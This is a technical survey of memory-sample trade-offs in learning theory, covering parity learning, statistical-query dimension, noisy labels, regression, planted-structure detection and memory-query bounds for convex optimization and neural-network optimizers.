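Raz's 2017 theorem doesn't cover this case. It summarizes the whole table by a single number that limits how well any belief can predict labels, and this number is useless when there are far fewer inputs than rules. A learner that remembers one sample can predict that input's label perfectly, and in a small set of inputs that one label is a large share of what there is to predict. Beame and colleagues instead track how the best possible prediction improves as a belief becomes more concentrated. The balanced-table condition handles the problem by giving rows and columns separate parameters.

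Garg and colleagues extended the result to every degree d up to 0.99m. A learner needs either memory on the order of the number of possible terms times m/d, or 2^(Ω(m/d)) samples. A higher degree allows many more terms but weakens the bound on samples. For example, with m = 100 and d = 10, the exponent in the sample bound is only 10 times an unknown constant.

Moshkovitz and Moshkovitz took a combinatorial approach, using a graph that connects each rule to every labelled sample consistent with it. The graph is mixing if about half of the possible connections are present between any large set of rules and any large set of labelled samples. They track the learner's "certainty", the average sum of the squared probabilities it assigns to the rules, and show that it can barely rise with each sample. Their first theorem applied only up to about 1.25κ bits of memory, where κ is the number of bits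 needed to name a rule. For parity that is 1.25n, far below the n²/25 that Raz had already proved. Their second theorem raised the limit to the order of κ² for strongly mixing classes, which matches Raz's result for parity up to a constant factor.

Garg and colleagues show that their balanced-table theorem implies this second result. Their theorem is also stronger when inputs and rules differ in length. It can give the product of the two lengths, while the mixing theorem and Raz's 2017 theorem can give at most the square of the shorter one.

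### Learning from averages

Another approach is to study which classes a learner can handle using only averages. A statistical query is a question such as "how often does the third bit match the label?", and the answer may be off by a small tolerance τ. A learner can answer such a query itself by tallying fresh samples, without storing them.

Steinhardt and colleagues turned this into a general upper bound, which Gonen and colleagues restate. If q queries with tolerance τ are enough to learn a class, then a learner can learn it with on the order of κ·log(q/τ) bits of memory and about q·κ/τ² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is often far less memory than storing the samples would take. But the bound doesn't help with parity, because two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. Comparing the labels with a wrong string's predictions therefore shows only that the string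 is wrong, not how close it is.

The statistical-query dimension measures this obstacle. It is the largest number D for which the class contains D rules whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/D. For parity, D is 2^n. Garg and colleagues showed that learning a class with dimension D requires Ω((log D)²) bits of memory or D^(Ω(1)) samples. Their result makes the balanced-table condition easier to use, since comparing pairs of rules takes far less work than checking every large block.

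A memory limit creates a serious barrier only if the dimension, D, is extremely large. In the copy-one-bit problem with 1,024 positions, any two rules are uncorrelated, so D is 1,024. The theorem then shows only that a learner needs either a constant times 100 bits of memory or a number of samples equal to 1,024 raised to a constant power, and both amounts are trivial.

### How close is a full characterization?

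Ideally, a single quantity would show whether any given class of rules needs a lot of memory to learn. The VC dimension plays this role for learnability without a memory limit. *A General Memory-Bounded Learning Algorithm* (Moshkovitz and Tishby, 2017) gave a condition, called separability, under which a class is learnable with little memory. Moshkovitz and Tishby noted that nobody knew whether another quantity, the statistical-query dimension, completely characterizes memory-bounded learning.

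A low dimension guarantees only weak learning, meaning predictions slightly better than chance. Boosting, the usual way to improve a weak learner, trains it repeatedly with more weight on the inputs it got wrong, then takes a majority vote of the resulting predictions. A learner with little memory can reweight its stream by skipping some samples. But this changes the distribution of the inputs, and rules that were easy to tell apart under the original distribution might not be under the new one.

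Gonen and colleagues therefore look at the dimension under every distribution close to the original, where close means that no input's probability changes by more than a certain factor. They proved a result in each direction:

- **Low dimension makes learning possible.** If the dimension is at most D under all distributions within a factor of about D or 1/ε³, whichever is larger, a learner can reach error ε with on the order of κ·log(D/ε) bits. The number of samples is polynomial in D/ε, times roughly κ.
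- **Learning implies low dimension.** If a learner with b bits and N samples can reach error 0.1ε, then the dimension is at most polynomial in N/ε or 2^(O(√b)), whichever is larger, under all distributions within a factor of 1/ε.

The two results match when the required error is small enough that 1/ε is comparable to D. For an ordinary target such as 99 percent accuracy, the algorithm may need low dimension over a much wider range of distributions than the lower bound covers. Gonen and colleagues conjecture that the characterization holds for every ε, and no one seems to have proved or disproved this since. Even the proved part assumes that the learner knows the distribution of the inputs, that all labels are correct, and that the numbers of inputs and rules are polynomially related.

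That last assumption matters if much of the input is irrelevant. Suppose a parity depends only on the first 100 bits of a 10,000-bit input, and the learner knows this. Storing whole samples takes about a million bits, but storing the relevant parts takes only about 10,000. The dimension is 2^100, which correctly predicts a memory requirement on the order of 100² bits, much less than storing the full samples would take.

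### Wrong labels

The results so far assume that every label is correct. In *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise*, Garg, Kothari and colleagues (2021) studied labels that are right with probability ½ + ε and wrong otherwise. Noise cannot make the problem easier, because a learner with correct labels could always add the noise itself. Noise also makes Gaussian elimination unreliable, because the method adds equations together. If labels are right 60 percent of the time, the sum of two equations is right only 52 percent of the time, and each further addition lowers that percentage.

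Learning a parity from noisy labels, each correct with probability 1/2 + ε, provably takes Ω(n²/ε) bits of memory or exponentially many samples. The proof resembles the one for correct labels, except that a noisy sample never rules out a string completely. If labels are correct 60 percent of the time, a rare input can multiply the overlap with a target belief by at most 1.2, whereas a correct label can double it. The learner therefore needs on the order of 1/ε times as many rare inputs, and its chance of reaching any given target falls accordingly.

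The best method Garg and colleagues describe stores on the order of n/ε² samples and looks for a string that agrees with clearly more than half of them. This takes about n²/ε² bits. At 60 percent accuracy, ε is 0.1, so the proved memory requirement is a constant times 10n² bits, while the method uses a constant times 100n² bits. They conjecture that the larger amount is necessary and expect a proof to require new techniques.

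### Quantum memory

Branching programs describe learners whose memory consists of ordinary bits, so these lower bounds don't automatically apply to quantum memory, which consists of qubits that can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Liu, Raz and Zhan (2023), in *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning with Classical-Quantum Hybrid Memory*, extended the parity result to learners with both kinds of memory. Such a learner needs Ω(n²) ordinary bits, Ω(n) qubits or exponentially many samples. A quantum memory of up to a constant times n qubits therefore doesn't remove the barrier, but the theorem leaves open whether a larger one would.

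Bouland and colleagues proved in 2026 that a quantum computer needs exponentially less memory than any ordinary computer for some other tasks on random data streams. A memory lower bound proved for ordinary bits therefore may not hold for qubits, so a guarantee that covers quantum learners needs a separate proof for each problem.

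## How much memory do the models used in statistics and machine learning need?

Few practical problems look like learning a parity. Statisticians and engineers mostly fit linear models, which add up weighted features of the input, and neural networks, which combine many such sums. A memory limit makes these models harder to learn too, but in the cases researchers have analyzed, a learner can make up for less memory with a moderate amount of extra data.

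### Why the parity proofs don't apply

Suppose inputs come from 1,000 groups and have 10,000 features, each 0 or 1, and a single feature decides the label in each group. Each rule in this class assigns a deciding feature to each group. A learner that knows the deciding features of half the groups predicts 75 percent of labels correctly, because it is always right in those groups and right half the time in the others. In parity learning, knowing half of the hidden string doesn't improve predictions.

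This partial progress breaks the balanced-table condition. One rule in 10,000 uses feature 1 in group 1, and one input in 2,000 belongs to group 1 and has a 1 in that position. All these rules give all these inputs the same label, forming a completely lopsided block large enough to rule out an exponential bound. The statistical-query dimension is also low. A learner can ask how often each feature matches the label in each group. This takes 10 million queries, which the learner can answer one at a time from fresh samples with little memory. Brown and colleagues note that the general frameworks built for parity-like classes don't appear to give useful bounds for problems like this.

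Most earlier lower bounds for regression never exceeded the size of one sample or of the finished model, whichever was larger. A common way to prove such bounds is to suppose that a different person holds each sample and count the bits these people must send one another. Each person can always send their whole sample, which takes d bits, so this method cannot prove that a learner needs more than d bits.

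### The core problem

To get past this limit, Brown and colleagues studied a problem with k groups, which they call subpopulations. Each sample consists of a random group's number and d features. In each group, between zero and ρ of the features are fixed, meaning they have the same value in every sample from that group. All other features are fair coin flips. After N samples, the learner sees one more group number with d features and has to decide whether those features came from the same source as the earlier samples or are all fair coin flips.

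If ρ is 1, half the groups have one fixed feature and the other half have none, so even a perfectly informed learner is right only 62.5 percent of the time. As the number of fixed features grows, the best possible accuracy approaches 100 percent.

Any learner that beats guessing by a fixed margin needs on the order of k²·d/(N·ρ⁴) bits of working memory, provided that ρ is small compared with the fourth root of d. Naming one fixed feature per group takes about k·log d bits. If we call this number κ, the bound for small ρ is d·κ·(κ/N), up to logarithmic factors. When the number of samples N is close to its minimum of about κ, the bound is about d·κ, roughly the memory needed to store every sample.

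A learner for an ordinary class of models can be used to solve the core problem. Label the real samples "structured", mix in strings of coin flips labelled "uniform", and train a classifier on the mixture. If the fixed feature in each group is always 1, a rule that copies this feature is right 75 percent of the time, on all the structured samples and half of the uniform ones. With reductions to the core problem, Brown and colleagues proved the memory bound for several classes:

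- rules that copy one feature per group, as in the example with 1,000 groups
- linear classifiers over pairs of features, with at most k nonzero weights
- DNF formulas with k conditions, each of which requires two input bits to be 1
- linear classifiers with k possible labels, where the score for each label depends on about log k features
- two-layer neural networks with k hidden units, each connected to about log k inputs

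The linear classifiers over pairs have one weight for each product of two input bits. The core problem fits this form if half of the input bits mark the sample's group, with a 1 in that group's position and 0 elsewhere. The product of group bit 7 and feature 200 is then 1 only if the sample belongs to group 7 and has a 1 for feature 200. Of the roughly d²/2 possible weights, only one per group needs to be nonzero to copy the right feature.

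These bounds apply even if the best rule in the class is right 75 percent of the time and the learner only has to reach 51 percent. For the rules that copy one feature per group, a known algorithm matches the bound up to logarithmic factors on any data. For the other classes, matching algorithms exist for the distributions in the proof, but it isn't clear whether they exist for all distributions.

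### Ten times the data for a tenth of the memory

With k = 1,000 groups, d = 10,000 features, ρ = 1 and 30,000 samples, each group appears about 30 times. For every feature in every group, the learner can use two bits to record whether the feature has always been 0, has always been 1, has varied, or hasn't appeared yet. This takes 20 million bits. On average, fewer than one varying feature per hundred groups looks fixed by chance.

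With 300,000 samples, the learner can track 1,000 features in each group at a time. It tracks the first 1,000 for 30,000 samples, records any that stayed fixed, clears the rest from memory and moves on to the next 1,000. The list of fixed features takes at most 15,000 bits.

| Samples | Features tracked at a time in each group | Working memory |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 20 million bits |
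| 300,000 | 1,000 | about 2 million bits |
| 3,000,000 | 100 | about 215,000 bits |

Using ten times as many samples cuts the memory needed about tenfold, and the lower bound falls at the same rate. In parity learning, a tenfold memory saving requires far more samples. For a hidden string of 1,000 bits, economical elimination takes about 250,000 bits of memory and 2,000 samples. Cutting the memory to 25,000 bits with the skipping method takes about 2^684 times as many samples. Raz's 2016 proof shows that no learner with 25,000 bits of memory is likely to succeed with fewer than about 2^41 (two trillion) samples.

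The difference depends on whether a learner can work on one part of the problem at a time. In the core problem, it can test 1,000 features while ignoring the other 9,000, then test more on fresh samples. A parity label depends on all the marked bits, so a learner that ignores some of them can't use the label.

A memory limit therefore only increases the amount of data a learner needs to solve problems like the core problem. Any guarantee that the learner cannot solve them would also have to limit the data.

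The constants in the proof are also far too small to give a useful number for this example. With ρ = 1, a perfectly informed learner answers "structured" 25 percentage points more often for structured strings than for uniform ones. With this gap, the full theorem's leading term is k²·d/(1.3 million × N), which is a quarter of a bit for 30,000 samples. The theorem also subtracts terms of order k² and k·d, with unstated constants, before dividing by N. If those constants are around 1, the bound rules nothing out unless k and d both exceed a million. The theorem shows how memory and data trade off in very large problems, but it doesn't give a practical threshold.

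### From one coin to many groups

The proof works with information cost, a measure that Braverman, Garg and Woodruff had introduced in 2020. For each sample, it counts how many bits the memory reveals about that sample at each later moment, beyond what the memory just before the sample's arrival already revealed. It then adds up these counts. If X_i is sample i and M_t is the memory after sample t, the information cost is

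Σ I(M_t ; X_i | M_{i−1}), summed over all i and all t from i to N,

where I(A; B | C) is the number of bits that A reveals about B to someone who already knows C. At any one moment, S bits of memory can reveal at most S bits about all past samples together. Over N moments, the cost is therefore at most N·S, so a lower bound on the cost divided by N is a lower bound on memory.

In the simplest case, each sample is a single bit. The stream either repeats the same bit or consists of fair coin flips, and the learner has to tell which. Two bits of memory are enough, so a direct memory bound would be trivial. But Brown and colleagues proved that the information cost is at least δ⁴/40 even when the stream consists of coin flips, however long it is. Here δ is the difference between how often the learner outputs "structured" for a repeated bit and for coin flips.

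The proof uses an observer who sees only the learner's memory and starts with even odds that the stream is all ones. If the stream is actually random, the observer's confidence in "all ones" must fall by at least δ²/4 on average, since otherwise the memory couldn't distinguish the two streams well enough. A 1 in the stream never lowers this confidence on average, so the fall must come from the zeros. The memory therefore tends to be in different states after a 0 than after a 1, which reveals something about the bits. The rest of the proof shows that the observer's confidence can't fall this far, whether in a few large steps or many small ones, unless the memory reveals at least δ⁴/40 bits of information in total.

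This extends to d features because a learner that handles d-bit samples can also solve the one-coin problem. The coin's stream goes into a randomly chosen feature, and made-up values fill the others. The learner cannot distinguish the real coin's feature from the rest, so on average only about 1/d of its information cost concerns that coin. This share has a fixed minimum, so the total must be at least on the order of d. In the same way, hiding the real group among k groups multiplies the information cost by k.

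Waiting for the next sample from the same group contributes another factor of k. Each group appears once every k samples on average, at unpredictable times. The learner has to keep what it knows about the group until the group's next sample, and the information cost includes that information again at every moment in between. The factor is k because, at each moment, the chance that the group's next sample is still to come is k times the chance that it comes immediately. The total is on the order of k²·d for small ρ, and dividing by N gives the memory bound.

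*Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model*, by Kazemi and Jog (2026), determines the information cost of telling any two coins apart, up to constant factors, when separate parties hold the flips and write messages on a shared board. Lower bounds in that model also hold for streams. The result applies to a version of the core problem in which each feature is 1 only with a small probability ν, as when features record which words appear in a document. The lower bound on information cost then grows by a factor of log(1/ν). For example, telling a coin that never lands heads from one that lands heads once in 1,000 flips takes around 1,000 flips. Each flip of the second coin carries about 0.011 bits, so the total is about 11 bits.

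### Why training can take more memory than the finished model

In the core problem, the learner doesn't yet know which features are fixed, so it has to remember coin flips that turn out to be irrelevant. In the example with 30,000 samples, the algorithm uses 20 million bits to find an answer that takes only 15,000 bits to store. The gap can be similarly large for linear classifiers over pairs of features. If k is close to d/2, a learner with close to the minimum number of samples needs about d² bits, up to logarithmic factors. This is roughly one bit for every possible weight, even though at most d/2 weights in the finished model are nonzero.

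Brown and colleagues use gaps like these to explain why engineers train large networks and then shrink them, by deleting connections or by training a smaller network to imitate the large one. The usual explanation is that good weights are easier to find in a larger network.

The memory theorem makes Brown and colleagues' explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. It bounds the memory that the best possible learner needs on a specially designed distribution, and doesn't show what real networks store in their extra weights. The argument is strongest when data is scarce, because the bound falls a hundredfold with 100 times as many samples. The theorem applies to learners that make one pass over their data, as models trained on very large datasets often do. Brown and colleagues conjecture that similar bounds hold for learners that reread their data.

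### Hidden patterns in noise

Memory also trades off gradually against samples when a learner looks for a weak pattern among many features. Brown and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Dagan and Shamir in which one unknown pair out of d features has a small correlation ε and all other pairs are uncorrelated. When ε is below about d^(−1/3), detecting the pair with N samples takes about d²/(ε²·N) bits of memory, up to logarithmic factors. This can be far more than one sample takes up, but it falls tenfold with ten times as many samples.

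*A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures* (Garg, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds of this kind for a range of hidden patterns, including the planted biclique. In a table of customers and products, a biclique is a set of customers who all bought the same set of products. Each sample is one customer's record for d products. Most records are coin flips, but with probability h/d a record has a 1 for all of h hidden products. The learner has to tell this source from pure coin flips. A one-pass learner needs on the order of d³/(N·h⁴·log d) bits, and with p passes the bound is p times lower.

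When the pattern is large, a learner can detect it by counting the ones in the whole stream. The pattern adds about h²·N/(2d) ones to the total, and chance variation in the total is about √(d·N)/2. The two are equal when N = d³/h⁴, which is a million samples for a million products and 1,000 hidden products. With 9 million samples, the pattern adds three times the typical chance variation, and the count fits in 44 bits. The lower bound shows that, up to logarithmic factors, no learner with so little memory can succeed with far fewer samples.

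Less is known about small patterns. When N = d, a known one-pass algorithm needs about d²/h² bits, while the lower bound is about d²/h⁴, both up to logarithmic factors. If h is around log d, the lower bound approaches d² as d grows, but very slowly. When d and N are both one million and h = 20, the lower-bound formula without its unspecified constant gives only about 300,000 bits, less than the size of one sample.

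The biclique bound follows from a general theorem about a table of random noise with N rows and d columns. The columns are divided into blocks of t columns each, and r random rows contain a pattern within one random block. Suppose that, averaged over all possible patterns, any given contents of one of these rows within the block are at most c times as likely as under pure noise. Then a learner that makes p passes over the data needs on the order of N·d/(p·c·r²·t) bits of memory. In the biclique problem, r grows in proportion to N, so the bound falls as N grows.

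Garg and colleagues also proved the first memory-sample trade-off for sparse principal component analysis. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data varies most, and the sparse version assumes that such a direction involves only ℓ of the d features. The detection problem is to distinguish pure noise, where every feature has a standard normal distribution, from data in which ℓ unknown features have the covariance matrix I + α·v·vᵀ. This matrix adds a small variance α along a hidden direction v. Every sample contains this signal, but it is very weak. The lower bound is nearly tight for learners with only about log n bits of memory, where n is the size of the problem.

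### Averages

The gap that Wu and colleagues found between computing an average and storing it follows from a general formula. It covers N noisy measurements of a list of d numbers whose squares add up to at most 1. With S bits of working memory, the smallest achievable average squared error is, up to constant factors,

2^(−2S/d) + (d/N)·(1 + ln(e·d)/(1 + 0.69·S/d)),

or a constant if that is smaller. The first term is the rounding error from writing the answer in S bits. In the second, d/N is the unavoidable error from having only N samples, and the fraction in the brackets is the extra cost of limited memory during learning. With on the order of d·log d bits, this fraction is no more than a constant.

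For a million numbers, the second term is about 7.2·d/N with two bits per number and about 2·d/N with 20 bits. So if rounding is negligible, the learner with a tenth of the memory needs about 3.6 times as many samples, up to the constants in the theorem. Once the learner has enough memory to store the answer, a shortage of working memory can raise the number of samples by at most a factor of order log d.

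The extra memory matters because the learner has to compress what it knows after every measurement, and each compression can lose information that later measurements would have made useful. The algorithm that matches the bound estimates the numbers in groups. When a group's estimates are accurate enough, it stores them compactly and reuses the workspace for the next group. To save more memory, it keeps only the remainder after dividing the count of positive measurements by a fixed number, and combines several such remainders to recover the estimate.

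### Linear regression

*Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Linear Regression with Small Error* (Sharan, Sidford and Valiant, 2019) gave the first lower bound for linear regression that applies to learners with much more memory than a sample takes up. The hidden rule is a direction x in d dimensions. Each sample is a list of d normally distributed numbers, and its label is the sum of these numbers weighted by the coordinates of x, plus an error of at most 2^(−d/5), or about 10^(−60) when d = 1,000.

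By the theorem, a learner with at most d²/4 bits of memory needs on the order of d·log log(1/ε) samples to find x to within a very small distance ε. A learner that can store d samples at high precision needs only those d samples, because it can solve the resulting linear equations. Storing the samples takes on the order of d²·log(1/ε) bits.

The proof adapts Raz's branching-program method by dividing the learner's progress into stages, each of which halves the remaining distance to x, and showing that a learner with limited memory can't get through them too quickly. But the resulting gap is narrow. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10^(−30), log₂ log₂(1/ε) is below 7. The best low-memory method that Sharan and colleagues mention is randomized Kaczmarz, which adjusts its guess after each sample to fit that sample. It needs on the order of d·log(1/ε) samples and as many bits of memory. Since log₂(1/ε)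 is about 100 in this example, the minimum number of samples for a low-memory learner could be anywhere from about 7d to 100d, ignoring constant factors.

In October 2026, OpenAI released results from an internal model alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The results include memory-sample lower bounds for regression with no error in the labels, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists under theoretical computer science.

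Sharan and colleagues expect memory to matter much more when the data varies far more in some directions than in others. The condition number measures this imbalance as the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. They conjecture that for some such data, finding x even to a modest accuracy requires either on the order of d² bits of memory or d times a power of the condition number in samples. Known methods that use less than d² memory do need more samples as the condition number grows. A learner that stores about d samples and solves the equations avoids this increase and needs only somewhat more precision in its calculations.

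## Does an optimizer pay for having little memory?

Engineers train neural networks by starting from a guess and improving it step by step. Optimization theory studies such methods and usually measures how many queries they need. In each query, the learner picks a point and receives information about the function being optimized at that point. In *Open Problem*, Woodworth and Srebro (2019) asked how the number of queries depends on memory. As in the streaming model, the learner may compute without limit during each step but can carry only M bits from one query to the next.

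### Finding a point in a hidden set

The basic task is the feasibility problem, in which a learner has to find any point in a convex set hidden in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The hidden set contains a smaller ball of radius ε. After each wrong guess, the learner receives a plane through the guessed point that has the whole hidden set on one side. In one dimension, this is like guessing a number from the answers "higher" and "lower".

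Convex optimization means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each query returns the function's height and its gradient, the direction of steepest ascent. All lower points are on the downhill side of the plane perpendicular to the gradient, so a method for the feasibility problem can also minimize convex functions. A lower bound for convex optimization therefore applies to feasibility too. A lower bound for feasibility may not apply to convex optimization, because the planes in a feasibility problem don't have to come from the gradients of a single function.

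Gradient descent takes a small step downhill and then discards the gradient. To get within ε of the lowest value of a function whose slope is at most 1, it needs on the order of 1/ε² queries. It stores only a few points, which takes on the order of d·ln(1/ε) bits.

Cutting-plane methods store the planes, which together enclose a shrinking region that must contain the solution. The center-of-mass method always queries the middle of this region, so each answer removes at least 37 percent of the remaining volume. It needs on the order of d·ln(1/ε) queries, and no method can improve on this order when ε is below 1/√d. But storing all the planes takes on the order of d²·ln²(1/ε) bits. *Memory-Constrained Algorithms for Convex Optimization via Recursive Cutting-Planes* (Blanchard, Zhang and Jaillet, 2023) reduced this to the order of d²·ln(1/ε) bits with a method that keeps only about d planes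 at a time.

### An example with 10,000 dimensions

Woodworth and Srebro's analysis includes explicit constants. For d = 10,000, it guarantees that the two methods succeed on every convex function with these resources:

| Accuracy ε | Gradient descent | Center of mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,600 queries, 35 kilobytes | 144,000 queries, 1.6 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | 360,000 queries, 51 kilobytes | 213,000 queries, 3.3 gigabytes |
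| 0.000001 | 36 trillion queries, 118 kilobytes | 489,000 queries, 16 gigabytes |

At an accuracy of 0.1, gradient descent uses both less memory and fewer queries. At an accuracy of one in a million, gradient descent would take more than a year at a million queries a second, while the center-of-mass method would need less than half a second's worth of queries. But computing an exact center of mass is intractable, and even the fastest practical cutting-plane methods need on the order of d³·ln(1/ε) computing steps in total.

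The 118 kilobytes in the last row are close to the minimum, since any method needs at least d·log₂(1/(2ε)) bits, or 24 kilobytes here, to write down its answer. The open problem was whether some method could use about this little memory and about as few queries as the center-of-mass method.

### Where memory makes no difference

Whether an optimizer with little memory needs more queries depends on the required accuracy ε. When ε is above about 1/√d, which is 0.01 in the example, gradient descent needs the fewest queries of any method, up to a constant factor, and close to the least possible memory. Unlimited memory therefore gives a learner no significant advantage at this low accuracy.

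### Medium accuracy

The medium regime runs from 1/√d down to roughly e^(−d·ln d), which is 10^(−40,000) for d = 10,000. No known method yet improves on the combinations of memory and queries that gradient descent and cutting planes use in this regime.

Marsden, Sharan and colleagues (2022) proved the first trade-off in *Efficient Convex Optimization Requires Superlinear Memory*. A learner with d^(1.25−δ) bits of memory needs on the order of d^(1+4δ/3) queries, up to logarithmic factors, for any δ between 0 and 0.25. Their hard function has a steep wall built from d/2 random rows of plus and minus ones. Only points nearly perpendicular to all the rows get past the wall, and queries behind it uncover a series of hidden directions one by one. To find them all, the learner must get past the wall in many different directions.

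A learner with about d² bits can store the rows once and avoid the wall from then on. Marsden and colleagues analyze a game to show that a learner with less memory must keep looking up the rows. A player sees all the rows, keeps M bits of notes, and must then name k clearly different directions nearly perpendicular to every row. Storing such directions takes about d·k bits. If M is a constant factor smaller than this, the player must look up at least d/5 rows again to win with probability 2/3. The optimizer faces this game again for each new batch of hidden directions.

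Later work strengthened the bound. *Quadratic Memory is Necessary for Optimal Query Complexity in Convex Optimization* (2023) covered deterministic algorithms, which make no random choices, with any memory well below d² bits. In July 2026, Menart, Nikolov and Shamir improved the bounds for both deterministic and randomized algorithms in *Stronger Memory-Query Tradeoffs for Convex Optimization*. They showed that whatever a learner stores about the wall, nearly all of its queries that get past the wall lie close to a flat, low-dimensional slice of the space. For deterministic algorithms, the proof places the next hidden direction perpendicular to that slice.

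The table gives the minimum number of queries for convex optimization with m bits of memory, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Result | Algorithms | Queries | With m = d^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsden and colleagues | all | d^(8/3)/m^(4/3) | nothing new |
| *Quadratic Memory is Necessary* | deterministic | d^(5/3)/m^(1/3) | d^1.17 |
| Menart and colleagues | all | d²/√m | d^1.25 |
| Menart and colleagues | deterministic | the smaller of d^1.6 and d^(8/3)/m^(2/3) | d^1.6 |

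The last bound shows that a small reduction in memory can sharply increase the number of queries needed. With on the order of d²·ln(1/ε) bits, a deterministic method needs only about d·ln(1/ε) queries. With slightly less memory, around d²/log d bits, it needs at least about d^(4/3) queries.

These bounds are still far below what gradient descent uses. They grow with d but hardly at all with the accuracy, so they don't rule out a low-memory method for convex optimization that is far faster than gradient descent. They also apply only at very high accuracy. The two theorems by Menart and colleagues apply when ε is about 1/d^6.5 and 1/d^7. With d = 10,000, these are about 10^(−26) and 10^(−28), so neither theorem covers the example with ε at one in a million.

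The answer is much more complete for the feasibility problem. In *Gradient Descent is Pareto-Optimal in the Oracle Complexity and Memory Tradeoff*, Blanchard (2024) proved that any learner with memory proportional to d needs about 1/ε² queries, as many as gradient descent. A deterministic learner with d^(1+δ) bits needs roughly (1/ε)^(2(1−δ)/(1+δ)) queries, up to a small power of d and a correction to the exponent that vanishes as d grows. Doubling the accuracy therefore quadruples the bound if memory is proportional to d, and multiplies it by about 1.6 if memory is d^1.5. A cutting-plane method with d²·ln(1/ε) bits needs only on the order of d more queries to double the accuracy.

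For randomized algorithms, Blanchard's bound is (1/ε)^(2(1−4δ)) divided by d^(2δ), with the same kind of correction. The bound no longer depends on accuracy once memory reaches d^1.25 bits.

### Very high accuracy

When ε is below about e^(−d·ln d), gradient descent is no longer the best low-memory method. Blanchard, Zhang and Jaillet give an algorithm that splits the d coordinates into p blocks. For each setting of the first block, it minimizes over the remaining blocks. The minimum value is a convex function of the first block, so a cutting-plane method can minimize it. The algorithm does this recursively, using on the order of (d²/p)·ln(1/ε) bits and (C·(d/p)·ln(1/ε))^p queries for some constant C.

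With p = d, the recursive method takes no more memory than gradient descent, up to a constant factor. For d = 10 and ε = 10^(−100), gradient descent needs on the order of 10^200 queries, while the recursive method needs about 10^24 if C is 1 and 10^44 if C is 100. The number of queries it needs is still exponential in d, and until recently nobody knew whether that was avoidable.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems*, showed in November that it isn't. For any ε up to e^(−d) and any δ from 0 to 1, a learner with d^(1+δ)·log(1/ε) bits needs at least

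(d·ln(1/ε))^(d^((1−δ)/8))

queries, up to logarithmic factors in the upper exponent. With the least memory, that exponent is about d^(1/8), while in the recursive method it is about d. The truth could be anywhere in between.

The proof builds a hidden set from several layers:

1. It picks P random subspaces. The hidden set consists of points that are perpendicular to all of them to within ε, with an extra condition that excludes points near the center of the ball.
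2. For the first subspace, it prepares a series of blurred copies, each sharper than the one before. The learner receives planes based on the blurriest copy until it finds a point perpendicular to that copy at the matching precision. Only then does it see planes based on the next copy. The number of copies is roughly ln(1/ε)/ln d, so a single layer forces about that many queries.
3. The layers are nested like the wheels of an odometer. The learner must work through all copies of the second subspace before the first layer advances by one copy, and so on down to layer P. With N copies per layer, this would take about N^P queries.

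In this simple version, a learner can take a shortcut by storing one vector that is perpendicular to both the second subspace and the current copy of the first. When the first layer advances, the vector is still nearly right, so the learner can skip most of the second layer. With two layers, it needs only about N·ln N queries instead of N².

Yu and Blanchard prevent this by preparing new copies of the second subspace each time the first layer advances. The copies only need to be accurate for points that pass the first layer's current test, because the first layer rejects all others. Yu and Blanchard can therefore distort the copies heavily in some directions, and a vector stored earlier will often fail the first layer's next test.

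The learner could store an accurate description of some copies, but its memory has to cover all N. For most copies, it can therefore hold only enough information to describe a small subspace of useful vectors, and there is a reasonable chance that none of these vectors will pass the next test. The proof shows that at least half of the copies in each layer remain hard to skip, so the number of queries still multiplies from layer to layer.

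The number of layers grows very slowly with d. Even for a billion dimensions and the least possible memory, the formula in the proof gives at most three layers if an unspecified constant is 1 or less. With ε = e^(−d), three layers give a bound of about 10^16 queries, which is lower than the old bound of order d·ln(1/ε), or 10^18, that holds for any amount of memory. The theorem establishes how the number of queries grows as d becomes very large, but it is of little use for problems of realistic size.

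### What this means for training neural networks

The lower bounds are proved with convex functions, and the loss of a neural network, which measures its errors as a function of its weights, isn't convex. The bounds still apply to any method that can minimize every function, because it would have to handle the convex ones too. But a training method only has to work on the losses that arise in practice, and the functions in these proofs were designed to be hard for learners with little memory. Nobody has shown that real losses contain anything like the random wall. The theorems also assume that the learner receives information only through queries, while a training program can read the examples directly.

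The required accuracy also matters. A network with a billion weights has d = 10^9, so the low-accuracy regime extends down to an ε of about 0.00003. Here ε is the gap from the lowest loss, divided by the product of the loss's steepest slope and the distance to the best weights. If that product is 100, getting within 0.01 of the lowest loss corresponds to an ε of 0.0001, which is within the low-accuracy regime. If the loss were convex, gradient descent would then be close to optimal in both memory and queries.

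The optimizers commonly used to train language models store relatively little. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes Adam-style optimizers as the most common choice for pretraining. They store two running averages for each weight. The newer optimizer Muon stores only one, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that it helped train the Kimi K2 models. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, Adam's averages contain 34 million numbers and Muon's contain 17 million. A full table of how each pair of weights jointly affects the loss would contain 280 trillion.

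Muon also learns faster, so more memory doesn't always mean faster training. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that AdamW, a variant of Adam, needs about 1.4 times as much computation as Muon and two related methods, SOAP and Shampoo, in models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) measured a speedup of 1.2 to 1.3 times for SOAP. These methods use the matrix structure of a network's weights, which the worst-case theorems don't consider.

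In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested how much an optimizer could gain from nearly complete information about the curvature of the loss. They trained models of up to 150 million weights with very large batches of data. Their method reached a target loss in 54 steps, while a version that ignored interactions between layers needed 78 and SOAP needed 292.

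For 150 million weights, the full curvature matrix would have about 2·10^16 entries. Abreu and colleagues avoided storing it by running many smaller optimization steps within each main step, which took much more computation. Their experiment suggests that richer curvature information can cut the number of steps severalfold, but it doesn't measure how much a memory limit hurts an optimizer.

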